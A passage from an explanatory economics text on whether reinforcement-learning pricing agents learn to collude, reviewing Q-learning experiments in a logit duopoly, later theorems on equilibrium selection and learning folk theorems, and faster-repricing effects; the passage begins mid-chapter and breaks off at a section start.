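Here π is the profit the agent has just earned, s′ is the state it has moved to, and max Q(s′, p′) is the highest estimate in the table for that state. The learning rate α determines how far the new experience shifts the old estimate.

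Suppose both sellers in the logit duopoly have been charging the monopoly price of 1.93, with δ = 0.95. Charging 1.93 forever is worth 0.337/0.05, or 6.74. The agent's estimate for a cut to 1.66 happens to be 6.90, so it tries the cut and earns 0.412. In the new state, it has just charged 1.66 and its rival 1.93. If the rival has tended to respond to such cuts with low prices, the agent's best estimate for that state might be only 6.30. With α = 0.15, the new estimate for the cut is

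0.85 × 6.90 + 0.15 × (0.412 + 0.95 × 6.30) = 6.82.

The estimate has fallen, even though no other price would have earned more in that period. If nothing else changes, two more trials will bring it below 6.74, and the agent will go back to charging 1.93. It will have learned that undercutting is unprofitable, even though it has no concept of punishment.

An agent that always charged the price with the highest estimate might never try the cut, so its designer makes it explore. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, each agent chose a random price with probability ε = e^(−0.000004t) in period t and otherwise the price with the highest estimate. This probability falls to one half after about 173,000 periods and to about 2 per cent after a million. Exploration sacrifices profit and makes learning harder for the other agent. A rival that prices at random doesn't retaliate, so an agent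 can learn about retaliation only once its rival has mostly stopped exploring.

Q-learning agents don't meet most of the monopoly theorem's assumptions. Unlike the sellers in Lamba and Zhuk's proof, a Q-learning agent never sees its rival's rule and doesn't try to infer it. It treats the rival's past prices like any other part of its environment. Its own rule isn't fixed, because any update can change which price has the highest estimated value. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learning agent eventually finds the best policy under certain conditions, including that its environment follows fixed laws. The proof doesn't cover two agents that learn at the same time, because each agent's environment changes as its rival learns. Rivals also react more slowly than in the theorem, so a seller that cuts its price keeps the extra profit for a whole period before its rival can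 respond.

### Two Q-learning agents in the logit duopoly

Calvano and colleagues spaced the 15 possible prices evenly from 1.43 to 1.97, which gave each agent a table of 3,375 entries. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate and ran 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither agent's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods, which eventually happened in nearly all sessions.

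The collusion index averaged between 0.70 and 0.90 across these combinations, and was 0.85 for the combination studied most closely. Among the sessions where both agents settled on the same price, the most common price was 1.78, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

Learning was slow. With mid-range settings, a session took 850,000 periods on average, which would be 97 years if prices changed every hour. The paper notes that prices began to rise long before the agents settled, and that a firm could train its software in simulation before using it. But training carried over poorly to a new rival, because the agents had mostly learned how to deal with one particular rival. When trained agents faced unfamiliar rivals, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

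To find out why prices were high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained agent to undercut its rival for a single period. In sessions that had settled at 1.93, a forced cut to 1.66 led the rival to drop its price by 18 per cent, to about 1.58. The agent that had cut, back under its own control, charged about 1.59. After cuts like this, prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the undercutting agent's discounted profit by about 3 per cent on average and was unprofitable in 97 per cent of cases. If the rival had not reacted, the same cut would have raised discounted profit by about 1 per cent.

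The response to small cuts was even stronger evidence of punishment. After a forced cut from 1.93 to 1.89, both agents lowered their prices to about 1.6 in the next period, well below the cut price. The paper notes that a punishment would overshoot like this, but a system drifting back to its resting point would not.

The agents also set roughly competitive prices when punishment couldn't work. Without any memory of past prices, they earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. At δ = 0.35, just below the level at which a grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price, the index fell to 0.16. Part of that small gain arose because the price grid did not contain the exact competitive price.

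The learned strategies were only roughly optimal. In about half of the sessions, each agent's strategy was a best response to the other's at the prices they charged, and on average the agents gave up only 0.2 per cent of the available profit. Their behaviour after other price pairs almost never met the standard of subgame-perfect equilibrium, although the average loss there was still below 2 per cent. Some of the punishments are therefore not credible threats in the usual sense, because the punishing agent could do better by responding differently. They still deter price cuts, because a trained agent follows its table whether or not punishing is in its interest.

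None of the agents learned a grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that exploration would have made one disastrous, because the first random price cut would have started a long price war. Training could therefore produce only strategies that raise prices again after punishing a cut.

### Taking turns

Calvano's agents responded to payoff-irrelevant past prices. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2018, final version 2021), Klein tested whether Q-learning agents can collude without doing so. Klein used Maskin and Tirole's alternating game, where an agent responds only to its rival's current price. This game also needs a smaller Q-table, with 225 entries instead of 3,375 when there are 15 prices.

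When there were only a few possible prices, the agents often settled on a collusive equilibrium sustained by rewards and punishments. With more prices, they increasingly ended up in Edgeworth cycles, the other pattern that Maskin and Tirole had found in this game. A finer price grid may favour cycles because it lets a seller take the whole market with a smaller price cut.

Klein found that the learned cycles kept average prices above the competitive level but were generally not equilibria, because at least one agent could have earned more by pricing differently. The same method thus produced collusion on a coarse price grid and less stable pricing on a fine one.

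Ballestero's thesis, *Collusion and artificial intelligence*, added random costs to the alternating game. The agents still reached stable high prices or Edgeworth cycles when costs varied little. As uncertainty grew, price wars became the only pattern. Profits remained above the competitive level, but collusion became harder to achieve. When costs vary, an agent that sees only the price can't tell whether a rival cut it because its costs fell or to win customers.

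### Genuine collusion and failure to learn

Suppose two agents charge 1.93 whatever has happened before. Because its rival would not react, an agent that switched to 1.66 would earn 0.412 in every period instead of 0.337, for a total of 8.24 instead of 6.74. The high price lasts only because neither agent has learned that switching earns more.

If each agent instead punished price cuts, even a perfectly informed seller would keep its price at 1.93. Anyone who saw only the steady price could not tell these two markets apart.

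According to Chica and colleagues, Calvano and colleagues later called collusion *genuine* if rewards and punishments sustain it and *spurious* if the agents have merely failed to find a profitable undercut. An experimenter can distinguish the two by forcing one agent to cut its price, then checking both whether the rival reacted and whether the cut was profitable.

Some economists use a broader definition. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) quotes one by Abada and co-authors, who count any supracompetitive outcome as algorithmic collusion if learning algorithms produced it and no human designed them to.

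Doubts about Q-learning go back to a 2008 study in which the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak simulated sellers that choose quantities rather than prices. Their Q-learning agents held back output, which raises the price. But as Calvano and colleagues point out, agents with no memory and no concern for the future held back even more. Such agents cannot punish anyone, so their high prices were probably a mistake.

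### Too little exploration

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin studied Q-learning agents in a setting modelled on energy markets. In Chica and colleagues' summary, Abada and Lambin argue that outcomes that look collusive come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated algorithms. An agent that has tried undercutting only a few times, or only while its rival was pricing at random, has a poor estimate of what undercutting is worth and may never correct it once exploration ends.

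Sophisticated software can have this problem too. Chica and colleagues trace it to a 1974 result by the economist Michael Rothschild about a single seller that doesn't know its demand. Even if this seller experiments optimally, it may settle permanently on the wrong price, because it learns about a price only by charging it and at some point further experiments no longer seem worthwhile.

In the logit duopoly, Calvano and colleagues found that the collusion index tended to be highest when agents explored extensively and changed their estimates slowly, although taking either to an extreme reduced it. More exploration also made the agents' strategies more likely to be best responses to each other. If too little exploration were the whole explanation for high prices, more exploration should lower them, so these results are good evidence that imperfect exploration does not explain the high prices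 in that market. They don't settle the matter for markets like Abada and Lambin's, where the agents face a different and harder problem.

### Learning only from the price charged

A Q-learning agent learns nothing about the prices it did not charge. A human shopkeeper who sells out at 7 dollars would suspect that 8 dollars might have worked. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, tested how much this limitation matters. They call the usual method, which updates only the estimate for the price charged, *asynchronous* updating. Under *synchronous* updating, the agent also calculates after each period what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updates all of those estimates together.

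In the simulated market, two sellers offer an identical product that costs 2 to supply, and whichever charges less serves all the customers. The monopoly price is 10, and the competitive price is just above 2. In the simplest version, the agents have no memory and care only about current profit, so no threat can influence them. Agents that updated synchronously reached a price of 2.13 within about 100 periods, while agents that updated asynchronously settled at a median price of 8.34, and never below 5.06 in 100 runs.

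The agents started with estimates between 10 and 20 for every price, although no price could earn more than 8. Each agent always charged the price with the highest estimate. That estimate then fell until another price had a higher one, so the agent tried one price after another. In one run, both agents settled on a price of 8.89 after 1,645 periods. Each was earning about 3.45, half of the market's profit at that price. Either agent could have won the whole market and earned 6.79 by cutting its price one step. But each had already tried the lower prices when its rival charged the same or less, and had lowered its estimates for them. Because the agents never charged those prices again, they never corrected those estimates.

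Asker and colleagues also tested intermediate designs, including one in which the agent knows only that a higher price never sells more. They then repeated the tests with agents that remember last period's prices and give future profit a weight of 0.95. The table shows the median price at which the agents settled, except where it gives a range:

| What the agent learns from | No memory, current profit only | Memory and future profit |
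|---|---|---|
| The price it charged | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| The price it charged, with random exploration | 4.15 to 8.03, depending on the amount | 9.58 |
| The price it charged, knowing that demand slopes down | All runs between 2.03 and 3.84 | 7.50 |
| Every possible price | 2.13 | 6.25 |
| Every possible price, with random exploration | Not needed | 4.59 |

The left-hand column shows that failure to learn can produce very high prices by itself. Random exploration lowered prices, but they remained very high in some cases even when agents tried every price at least 48 times. Giving agents a single fact about demand lowered prices much more. Asker and colleagues also ran asynchronous agents that remembered past prices but gave no weight to future profit. Their median price was 8.75, so much of the gap between 10 and the competitive price can arise even when punishment plays no role.

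The right-hand column gives the other side some support. Agents that learned about every price still settled on prices far above the competitive level when they gave weight to future profits. Asker and colleagues show that the expected consequences of a price cut can sustain such prices, as they do under a trigger strategy. But those expectations may be inaccurate. Synchronous updating correctly calculates the immediate profit an agent would have earned from a cut, but not what would have followed, because the agents never visit the states that a cut would lead to. The fall from 6.25 to 4.59 with random exploration suggests that some of those expectations were wrong.

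The left-hand column also seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues, whose agents priced almost competitively when they had no memory. The way exploration ended may partly explain the difference. In Calvano's logit duopoly, exploration faded gradually, so the agents had a long time to correct their estimates against a rival that had almost stopped exploring. Asker's agents stopped exploring abruptly after 10,000 periods, when 40 per cent of choices were still random in the most exploratory version. Another of Calvano's results fits Asker's account better. Agents that began with very high estimates and did not explore at random learned to collude "almost perfectly". Their design is close to the one that produced a price of 8.34 when no threat was possible, so Calvano's result is weak evidence of genuine collusion.

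### Learning in step

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza offer another explanation for high prices without threats, which they call *spontaneous coupling*. As Chica and colleagues describe it, agents that rarely explore develop similar errors in their estimates. These shared errors synchronise their choices, and the agents repeatedly return to high prices.

The logit duopoly with only two prices, 1.47 and 1.93, shows how this could happen. The low price always earns more against a given rival price: 0.368 rather than 0.337 if the rival charges 1.93, and 0.223 rather than 0.118 if it charges 1.47. But if the two agents usually charge the same price at the same time, each mostly earns 0.337 when it charges the high price and 0.223 when it charges the low one, so both estimate that the high price earns more.

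If one agent learns that undercutting is profitable, the other soon follows and both charge 1.47. Their estimates for the low price then fall towards the value of earning 0.223 a period, while their estimates for the high price don't change because neither agent is charging it. Eventually both estimate that the high price is worth more, and they return to it at about the same time.

Coupling depends on estimates that go out of date, so it should disappear when agents update their estimates for every price after every period. As this account predicts, Asker's synchronous agents with no memory converged quickly to the competitive price. Coupling explains the trained agents in Calvano and colleagues less well. In nearly two thirds of those sessions, prices ended up constant rather than cycling, and the agents responded to a forced price cut by pricing below the cut. Coupling alone gives no reason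 to expect that response. It could still have helped raise prices early in training, before the agents had learned to punish.

### Choosing a learning agent in the first place

Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel raise a different objection in *Artificial Collusion* (2022). They treat the choice of software as its own game, in which each firm picks an algorithm based on how it will perform against its rival's. It follows, as Frick (2026) describes in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, that a firm that can profit by exploiting a rival's Q-learning agent will do so instead of running a Q-learning agent of its own. Two Q-learning agents might therefore collude in a simulation even though competing firms would never both choose to use them.

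The objection is strongest during training. Calvano and colleagues showed that trained agents' strategies are so close to best responses that even a very clever opponent could gain little by exploiting them. But they left open whether an opponent could exploit the agents while they were still learning. A seller that posts random prices for hundreds of thousands of periods is easy to exploit, and those prices also reduce its own profit.

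Frick replies that den Boer and co-authors themselves say firms would choose such algorithms if the firms are patient or the algorithms learn quickly. This reply depends on whether faster learning is possible, since few firms would wait decades for an algorithm to finish training.

### How prices lock in

Chica and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2025, proved when Q-learning agents will keep charging a high price. Their agents explore until a deadline and from then on always charge the price with the highest estimate. The agents stay at the high price forever if two conditions hold at the deadline:

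- The high price has the highest estimate, both in the state where the agents find themselves at the deadline and in the state where both have just charged the high price.
- In the latter state, no other price has an estimate above the true value of charging the high price forever. At 1.93 in the logit duopoly, that value is 6.74.

Both conditions can hold even when undercutting is profitable. An agent that has never cut its price from 1.93 still has its initial estimate of the cut's value. If that estimate was zero, both conditions can easily hold, and the agent will never learn that a cut would be worth 8.24 against a rival that doesn't react.

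Chica and colleagues also showed that agents can reach this situation by chance. If the agents start from a table of zeros, there is some probability that they all choose the high price in every period of exploration. This gives a lower bound on the probability of lock-in, but with two sellers and 15 prices, the bound is at most 1 in 50,625. Chica and colleagues call it crude because it counts only one of the many ways lock-in could happen, and they don't estimate how often lock-in occurs. The same argument applies to the competitive price if that price earns a positive profit. Two identical pairs of agents in identical markets could therefore lock in at different prices, depending only on their early random choices.

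Agents that settle at the same high price may have very different Q-tables. Chica and colleagues describe three possibilities. In *naive collusion*, the agents charge the high price after any history. This is an equilibrium only if the high price is an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which 1.93 is not. The agents might instead have learned a grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if they are patient enough. Or they might respond to a price cut with the competitive price and then return to the high price in steps, which most resembles the behaviour in Calvano's experiment.

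The proofs help to reconcile the two sides of the dispute. An agent that has explored only briefly may assign a low value to undercutting because it has hardly tried it. Chica and colleagues note that after long exploration, when the agent has revised its estimate many times, a low value reflects punishment it has experienced. The prolonged training in Calvano's experiment therefore makes its evidence of genuine collusion convincing, but also makes the experiment hard to apply to real firms.

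### Faster learners and a stricter test

In a paper from April 2026, revised that October, Frick asked whether a more modern method, soft actor-critic, could learn to collude in less time. It uses one neural network to estimate the value of any price in any state and another to set the price. Each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices, so the agent does not have to visit thousands of table entries separately. It also learns where to explore more or less.

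Frick ran 100 simulations in the same logit duopoly for 50,000 periods each, while Q-learning needs several hundred thousand or more. If prices changed hourly, 50,000 periods would take about six years. The final collusion index ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. Its average was about 0.3, which is far from monopoly and below the index of about 0.4 that random pricing would have produced.

Frick then forced each agent to undercut for one period. The cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of the tests. In those cases, the rival punished the cut by charging a low price for one period, and both agents then gradually raised their prices again. Of the unprofitable cuts, 83 per cent remained unprofitable when the agent repeated them for five periods.

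In the other 64 per cent of tests the cut raised profit, but typically by only hundredths of a per cent or less over the following 100 periods. These gains were small largely because prices were low enough to leave little to gain from undercutting, so they do not show that punishment almost worked. If both sellers charge 1.56, the collusion index is about 0.3, and the best possible cut raises profit by about 0.9 per cent for one period. Spread over 100 periods, that is about 0.01 per cent, even if the rival never reacts.

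The share of unprofitable cuts is hard to interpret for the same reason. It was 41 per cent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, and fell to 29 per cent after 30,000 before rising to 36 per cent. An agent can pass the test at a low price without having learned much about punishment. Runs that combine a high price with an unprofitable cut are stronger evidence, and the two were weakly correlated (0.20).

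Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another modern learning method, which raised the index above 0.8 in only about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. But these agents charged high prices unconditionally and did not punish price cuts, so a rival could have undercut them and kept the gain.

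## Which equilibria learning settles on

The folk theorem shows that a repeated market with patient sellers has many equilibria. *Equilibrium selection* is the question of which one the sellers end up in. The monopoly theorem addresses it by restricting the analysis to Markov-perfect equilibria, all of which give at least one seller high profits. The question needs a different answer for learned agents, because they adjust to experience, and some equilibria may be easier to find or harder to leave than others.

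A theorem about learning may prove only that learning sometimes ends at a given outcome. To match the monopoly theorem, it would have to prove that learning leads to high profits from any starting point. In October 2026, Wang and Wu proved a result of this stronger kind for a learning rule they designed.

### Low profits make sellers restless

Each seller in Wang and Wu's model has a belief about its rival's rule, which consists of the probability of each possible action after each recent history. Time is divided into long epochs, and each epoch has four steps:

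1. **Play.** Every seller keeps its rule fixed for the whole epoch and records what it observes.
2. **Test.** Each seller decides at random whether to test its belief against these observations. The test rejects the belief if the rival's behaviour differs from it by more than a set tolerance.
3. **Revise.** A seller whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A seller whose belief passes usually keeps it, but with probability ξ^f(V) it *explores* by drawing a new belief anyway. Here V is the discounted profit the seller expects, f is a positive function that increases with V, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. The more a seller expects to earn, the less it explores.
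4. **Respond.** Each seller adopts a smoothed best response to its belief. This rule favours the actions with the highest long-run profit but gives every action some chance.

If all the beliefs are roughly right, each seller's rule is close to the best response to its rival's actual rule, so the sellers are in an approximate equilibrium. If some beliefs are wrong, tests soon reject them, and the sellers keep drawing new ones until they find a combination that passes. Any belief can come up in a draw, so this search can end in any approximate equilibrium, competitive or collusive.

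The sellers leave an equilibrium when one of them explores and forms a new belief. The new belief changes that seller's rule, which can make its rival's belief wrong and restart the search. The seller with the lowest profit is the most likely to explore, so its profit determines how long the equilibrium lasts.

Take two sellers with no costs who choose how much to sell, where the price is 12 minus their total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each sells 4 and earns 16. They maximise their joint profit by selling 6 in total, which earns them 36. Suppose that ξ is 0.01 and that, for the outcomes below, f(V) equals the seller's average profit per period minus 15. The table shows how likely each seller is to explore after its belief passes a test:

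| Candidate equilibrium | A's profit | B's profit | Chance that A explores | Chance that B explores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive output (4 each) | 16 | 16 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Monopoly output, unequal shares (3.25 and 2.75) | 19.5 | 16.5 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Slightly restricted output (3.5 each) | 17.5 | 17.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Monopoly output, equal shares (3 each) | 18 | 18 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

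Equal shares of the monopoly output last about 10,000 times as long as competitive output. If ξ falls to 0.0001, they last 100 million times as long. As ξ approaches zero, this advantage outweighs any difference in how often the search finds each equilibrium. Outcomes that keep a positive share of the time in this limit are *stochastically stable*. Wang and Wu proved that the stochastically stable outcomes are exactly the approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest f(V) among the sellers. If all sellers use the same f, learning therefore selects the outcome that is best for the worst-off seller.

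This outcome need not maximise joint profit. If equal shares of the monopoly output were not available, learning would select the outcome in which each seller earns 17.5 over the unequal split, even though the latter earns them more in total. A seller can also gain from exploring more readily, which a lower exponent causes. If A's exponent were a third of B's at every level of profit, learning would select the unequal split that gives A 19.5.

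### "Inevitable" collusion in quantities

Wang and Wu apply this result to repeated Cournot competition, in which sellers choose quantities and the market sets the price. The sellers observe a public and possibly noisy record of everyone's output, and their rules can depend on the last L observations. The one-shot game must have a strict equilibrium, where any seller that changed its output alone would lose money, and some other set of outputs must earn every seller more. The theorem then requires three things:

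- **Patience:** the discount factor δ is close enough to 1.
- **Recall:** L is large enough.
- **Monitoring accuracy:** noise is rarely large enough to hide a change in a seller's output.

Under these conditions, the designer can choose the learning parameters so that every stochastically stable outcome has a collusion index above zero. If the sellers are identical and equal outputs can maximise joint profit, the index can be arbitrarily close to 1. Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable under these conditions and learning dynamics". Competitive output in every period is still an equilibrium, but it is not stochastically stable.

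Their index is based on the profit of the worst-off seller. When sellers have different costs, an index above zero means only that this seller earns more than the lowest competitive profit. A low-cost seller may not gain from the arrangement.

The three conditions ensure that at least one collusive equilibrium exists. In the proof, sellers restrict their output until an observation reveals a departure, then produce the competitive output for a fixed number of periods. In the example above, a seller that raises its output from 3 to 4.5 earns 20.25 instead of 18, a gain of 2.25. Each period of punishment costs it 2, so two periods are enough. The sellers must therefore remember two periods and, without noise, have a δ above about 0.67. Since learning selects the equilibrium with the highest minimum profit, that minimum must be about as high as this equilibrium's or higher. Longer recall cannot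 lower the minimum profit that sellers expect in the selected outcome, because they can ignore the older observations.

The high profits in this theorem are collusive in Calvano and colleagues' sense. The selected rules are approximate best responses to each other, so a seller could gain at most a little by departing from its rule. Sellers hold their output below the competitive level because they expect their rivals to react to an increase.

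### Wang and Wu's model and the six premises

Most of the monopoly theorem's premises have a counterpart in this model:

| Monopoly theorem | Wang and Wu |
|---|---|
| Two similar sellers | Any number of sellers, who must be identical only for the near-monopoly result |
| Almost instant reactions | Patient sellers who observe output accurately |
| Rules stay fixed between revisions | Rules stay fixed during an epoch |
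| A reviser can work out its rival's rule | Tests reject wrong beliefs, and random draws replace them |
| Revisers look ahead and optimise exactly | Sellers choose a smoothed best response and treat the rival's rule as permanent |
| Revisers respond only to the rival's current rule | Revisions use only the current belief and the latest epoch's data, but rules may punish past behaviour |

The two theorems reach similar conclusions for different reasons, and the biggest difference is in the sellers' foresight. In Lamba and Zhuk's proof, a seller adopts tit-for-tat because it predicts how its rival will respond at the next revision. Wang and Wu's sellers consider future profits but never predict a revision. They leave the competitive outcome because low profits make them explore, though they have no particular reason to expect an improvement. Their rules can also react to payoff-irrelevant history,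 which Maskin and Tirole's definition excludes.

Wang and Wu's result depends heavily on its exploration rule, which they designed to produce this kind of selection. The agents in Calvano and colleagues' simulations explored on a fixed schedule, regardless of what they earned. No commercial pricing agent is known to learn the way Wang and Wu describe.

Such a learning procedure would also be hard to build. Wang and Wu acknowledge that sellers would need a model of the market and would have to coordinate their epochs and repeatedly restart the game from an empty history to collect data. Real competitors could hardly do this without communicating. The number of possible beliefs also grows very quickly. With two sellers, five possible outputs and one period of memory, there are 25 possible histories and about 3 × 10¹⁷ deterministic rules that a rival could follow. The theorem gives no upper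 bound on how long the search takes, and the small ξ that makes the monopoly outcome last also makes sellers slow to leave a worse outcome.

The choice of quantities over prices may matter less. The selection theorem covers any finite game that meets its technical conditions, and the logit duopoly also has a competitive equilibrium and prices that both sellers prefer to it. A similar result for prices therefore seems plausible, but Wang and Wu have not proved one.

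### Folk theorems for learning agents

For more familiar learning methods, the proofs show only that collusion is reachable. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) studies Q-learning agents that remember a fixed number of past periods. It starts from a version of the folk theorem for limited memory. Patient sellers can come close to almost any division of profits that the folk theorem allows, in an equilibrium where any seller that deviates earns less.

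The paper proves that agents can stay in such an equilibrium while they learn. If their initial Q-tables are close enough to the tables that support the equilibrium, and they update their estimates in small enough steps, then with probability arbitrarily close to 1, the action with the highest estimate in each state never changes. This is because the best action in each state has a higher value than the next best by some margin, so small errors in the estimates cannot change their order.

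This result does not explain how agents would find the equilibrium. It also applies to competition, so agents that start close to "always charge 1.47" will probably stay there too. The paper concludes that algorithmic collusion is "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning", which goes beyond what the theorems prove. Estimating how likely each equilibrium is would require knowing how many starting points lead to it, which the paper leaves for future work.

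A second theorem in the paper covers gradient learning, in which an agent repeatedly adjusts its rule in the direction that seems to raise its profit. These agents also stay close to an equilibrium if they start near it. However, the theorem determines their behaviour only after histories that occur in that equilibrium. It does not establish how they would respond to a price cut that never happens, so they may not learn the exact punishment.

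Clemens Possnig, one of the paper's four authors, had earlier studied actor-critic agents, which learn a pricing or output rule alongside an estimate of its value. According to Chica and colleagues, Possnig's *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (2023) shows that in repeated quantity competition, such agents reach a collusive equilibrium with positive probability if they observe more than last period's price. Possnig also warns that learning may lead to outcomes outside the folk theorem's range. Frick notes that Possnig's proofs do not apply to the neural-network agents in Frick's simulations, and that learning agents in this kind of market are not generally guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

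In *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality*, Cartea, Chang and colleagues (2026) proved a result that does not require agents to start near a collusive equilibrium. Their agents count how often each seller took each action after each recent history. They treat these frequencies as fixed rules, calculate the long-run profit from each of their own actions, and usually choose the most profitable one. The theorem applies to repeated potential games, in which a single function captures every player's gain from changing its own action. Cournot competition with linear demand is one example.

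Agents in these games always converge to approximate equilibria. If they observe each other's actions perfectly, remember enough, are patient and make few mistakes, then for almost any division of profits the folk theorem allows, they have a positive probability of learning an equilibrium that delivers it. This result does not determine which equilibrium they will learn. Chang (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, an Oxford thesis that contains a version of the proof, adds that the probability of reaching a particular equilibrium can be negligible. That probability is close to 1 if the agents start with beliefs near the equilibrium and update them slowly.

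Even agents that learn a collusive equilibrium may rarely charge high prices. Chang's example is the grim trigger with one period of memory. Any mistake starts a price war, which ends only when both sellers charge the high price by mistake at the same time. If each seller errs in 1 per cent of periods, high prices last about 50 periods on average and price wars about 10,000. Prices are therefore high only about 0.5 per cent of the time. This still qualifies as high profit under the theorem, which measures discounted profit from a moment when the sellers are cooperating.

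Chang calls the results "highly asymptotic", meaning they describe behavior after a very long time. In numerical experiments with two possible prices, Chang found that these agents learned either permanent competition or the one-period grim trigger. As agents became more patient, more starting points led to the grim trigger. Q-learning agents in the same market could also settle on strategies that were not equilibria.

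### Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma

The logit duopoly with only two prices, 1.47 and 1.93, is a prisoner's dilemma because each seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges, but both earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learning can move from permanent low prices to collusion in this kind of game. The two agents remember one period and share a single Q-table, an arrangement known as self-play.

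In the simplest version, the agents never explore and begin by always charging the low price. At δ = 0.95, the proof works as follows in the logit market:

1. Both agents charge 1.47, so their estimate for repeating that price falls towards 0.223/0.05, or 4.46. Their initial estimate for switching to 1.93 is higher, say 5. Once the estimate for 1.47 falls below 5, both agents switch.
2. After both have charged 1.93, the table still favours 1.47, so the agents begin to alternate between the two prices. Their estimate for going back to 1.47 falls towards 5.57. If their initial estimate for staying at 1.93 is 6, they eventually stay.
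3. Both agents now charge 1.93 in every period, and their estimate for doing so rises towards 6.74.

The agents have learned a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov, in which each seller charges the high price if both charged the same price last period and the low price otherwise. After a price cut, both sellers charge the low price for one period and then return to the high price. The cut gains a seller 0.031 and the punishment costs it 0.114 a period later, so cutting is unprofitable if δ is above about 0.27. This is genuine collusion, and one mistake does not cause a long price war.

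Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to agents that explore a little and learn in small steps, showing that these agents reach a cooperative strategy with high probability. In their simulations, agents that explored 20 per cent of the time never learned to cooperate.

The outcome depends on the agents' initial estimates. In the example without exploration, the estimate for first switching to 1.93 must be between 4.46 and 5.57, and the estimate for staying there must be between 5.57 and 6.74. If the first estimate were zero, the agents would charge 1.47 forever.

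Bertrand and colleagues describe self-play as the major limitation of their analysis. Agents that share a table raise their prices at the same moment, so neither loses customers by raising its price first. A seller that learned separately might raise its price alone and earn only 0.118.

*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) studies agents that have separate tables and never stop exploring or learning. Such agents never settle permanently on one pair of strategies, so the paper measures how much time they spend using each pair. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if learning steps are small enough, the agents can keep moving between all pairs in which each strategy is the best response to something. Collusion is therefore never permanent, but the agents may still collude most of the time.

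To predict which simulations would be mostly cooperative, Meylahn and Schäfer compared the stability of win-stay, lose-shift with that of permanent low pricing. A strategy is more stable when its preferred actions have a larger lead over the alternatives, because random errors are then less likely to reverse the order. The comparison is a heuristic rather than a proof, but its predictions were fairly accurate, scoring 0.85 to 0.95 on a standard measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect.

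A rough version of the comparison favours competition in the two-price logit market. If we ignore the effect of exploration, the smallest lead at δ = 0.95 is about 0.077 under win-stay, lose-shift and 0.105 under permanent low pricing. Q-learning agents that kept exploring in this market would probably spend more time competing than colluding, even though agents can learn to collude there through self-play.

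## High prices without threats of punishment

In the collusive equilibria that learning agents reach, prices stay high because undercutting provokes retaliation. Prices can also stay above the competitive level when nobody retaliates, and in some of these cases neither seller is making a mistake.

### One seller reprices faster

For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay gathered data on large online retailers. Some updated their prices once a week, others several times an hour. They then modeled how this difference in frequency affects prices in Markov-perfect equilibrium. Their *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025) restates the model with a worked example.

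The slow seller sets a price at the start of each period and keeps it until the end. The fast seller sets its price at the same time but can change it partway through, after seeing what the slow seller charges. Let α be the share of the period that remains at that point. If one seller can reprice every hour and the other every 15 minutes, α is 3/4. Neither seller has any costs. A seller that charges p when its rival charges q sells 1 − 0.75p + 0.5q. At equal speeds, both charge 1 and earn 0.75. At the monopoly price of 2, each earns 1.

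When the fast seller reprices, the slow seller can no longer respond in that period. The fast seller therefore charges the price (2 + q)/3, where q is the slow seller's price, because this maximises its current profit. If the slow seller raises its price, the fast seller's best price rises by a third as much.

The slow seller takes this into account. If it raised its price from 1.00 to 1.14 and the fast seller stayed at 1.00, the slow seller's profit would fall to 0.735. But a fast seller that reacts at once (α = 1) raises its own price to 1.05, which returns some customers to the slow seller and brings its profit to 0.762. This is more than the slow seller earns when both prices are 1.00, so both prices rise. The fast seller gains more, earning 0.823, because its price is lower.

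In this market, the slow seller's equilibrium price is 8/(8 − α). If the slow seller reprices hourly and the fast one every quarter-hour, the slow seller charges 1.10 and the fast one 1.03. If the slow seller reprices weekly and the fast one several times an hour, α is above 0.99.

The fast seller replies with its most profitable price, and it would choose the same price if it had no memory of earlier periods. The effect is modest, with a collusion index of about 0.17 at α = 1, but it is stable. If the slow seller bought software that only matched its rival's speed, both would go back to earning 0.750. In the law article *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) treat this as a separate kind of harm to consumers because it arises from competition between algorithms.

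Committing to a reactive rule has a similar effect even when both sellers can change prices equally fast. Brown and MacKay showed in 2023 that if both sellers commit at the same time to rules that depend on the other's price, they do not reach the competitive price. In the example, if each rule raises its seller's price by s for every unit increase in the rival's, the equilibrium price is 1/(1 − s/2), because each seller knows that the other will partly match its increases. The price is 1.20 for s = 1/3 and approaches the monopoly price of 2.00 as s approaches 1, where the rules become price matching.

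### Coercion by the faster seller

In the 2025 paper, one seller has both advantages because it reacts within the period and keeps its rule for many periods. Its rival cares only about current profit, so ordinary collusion is impossible.

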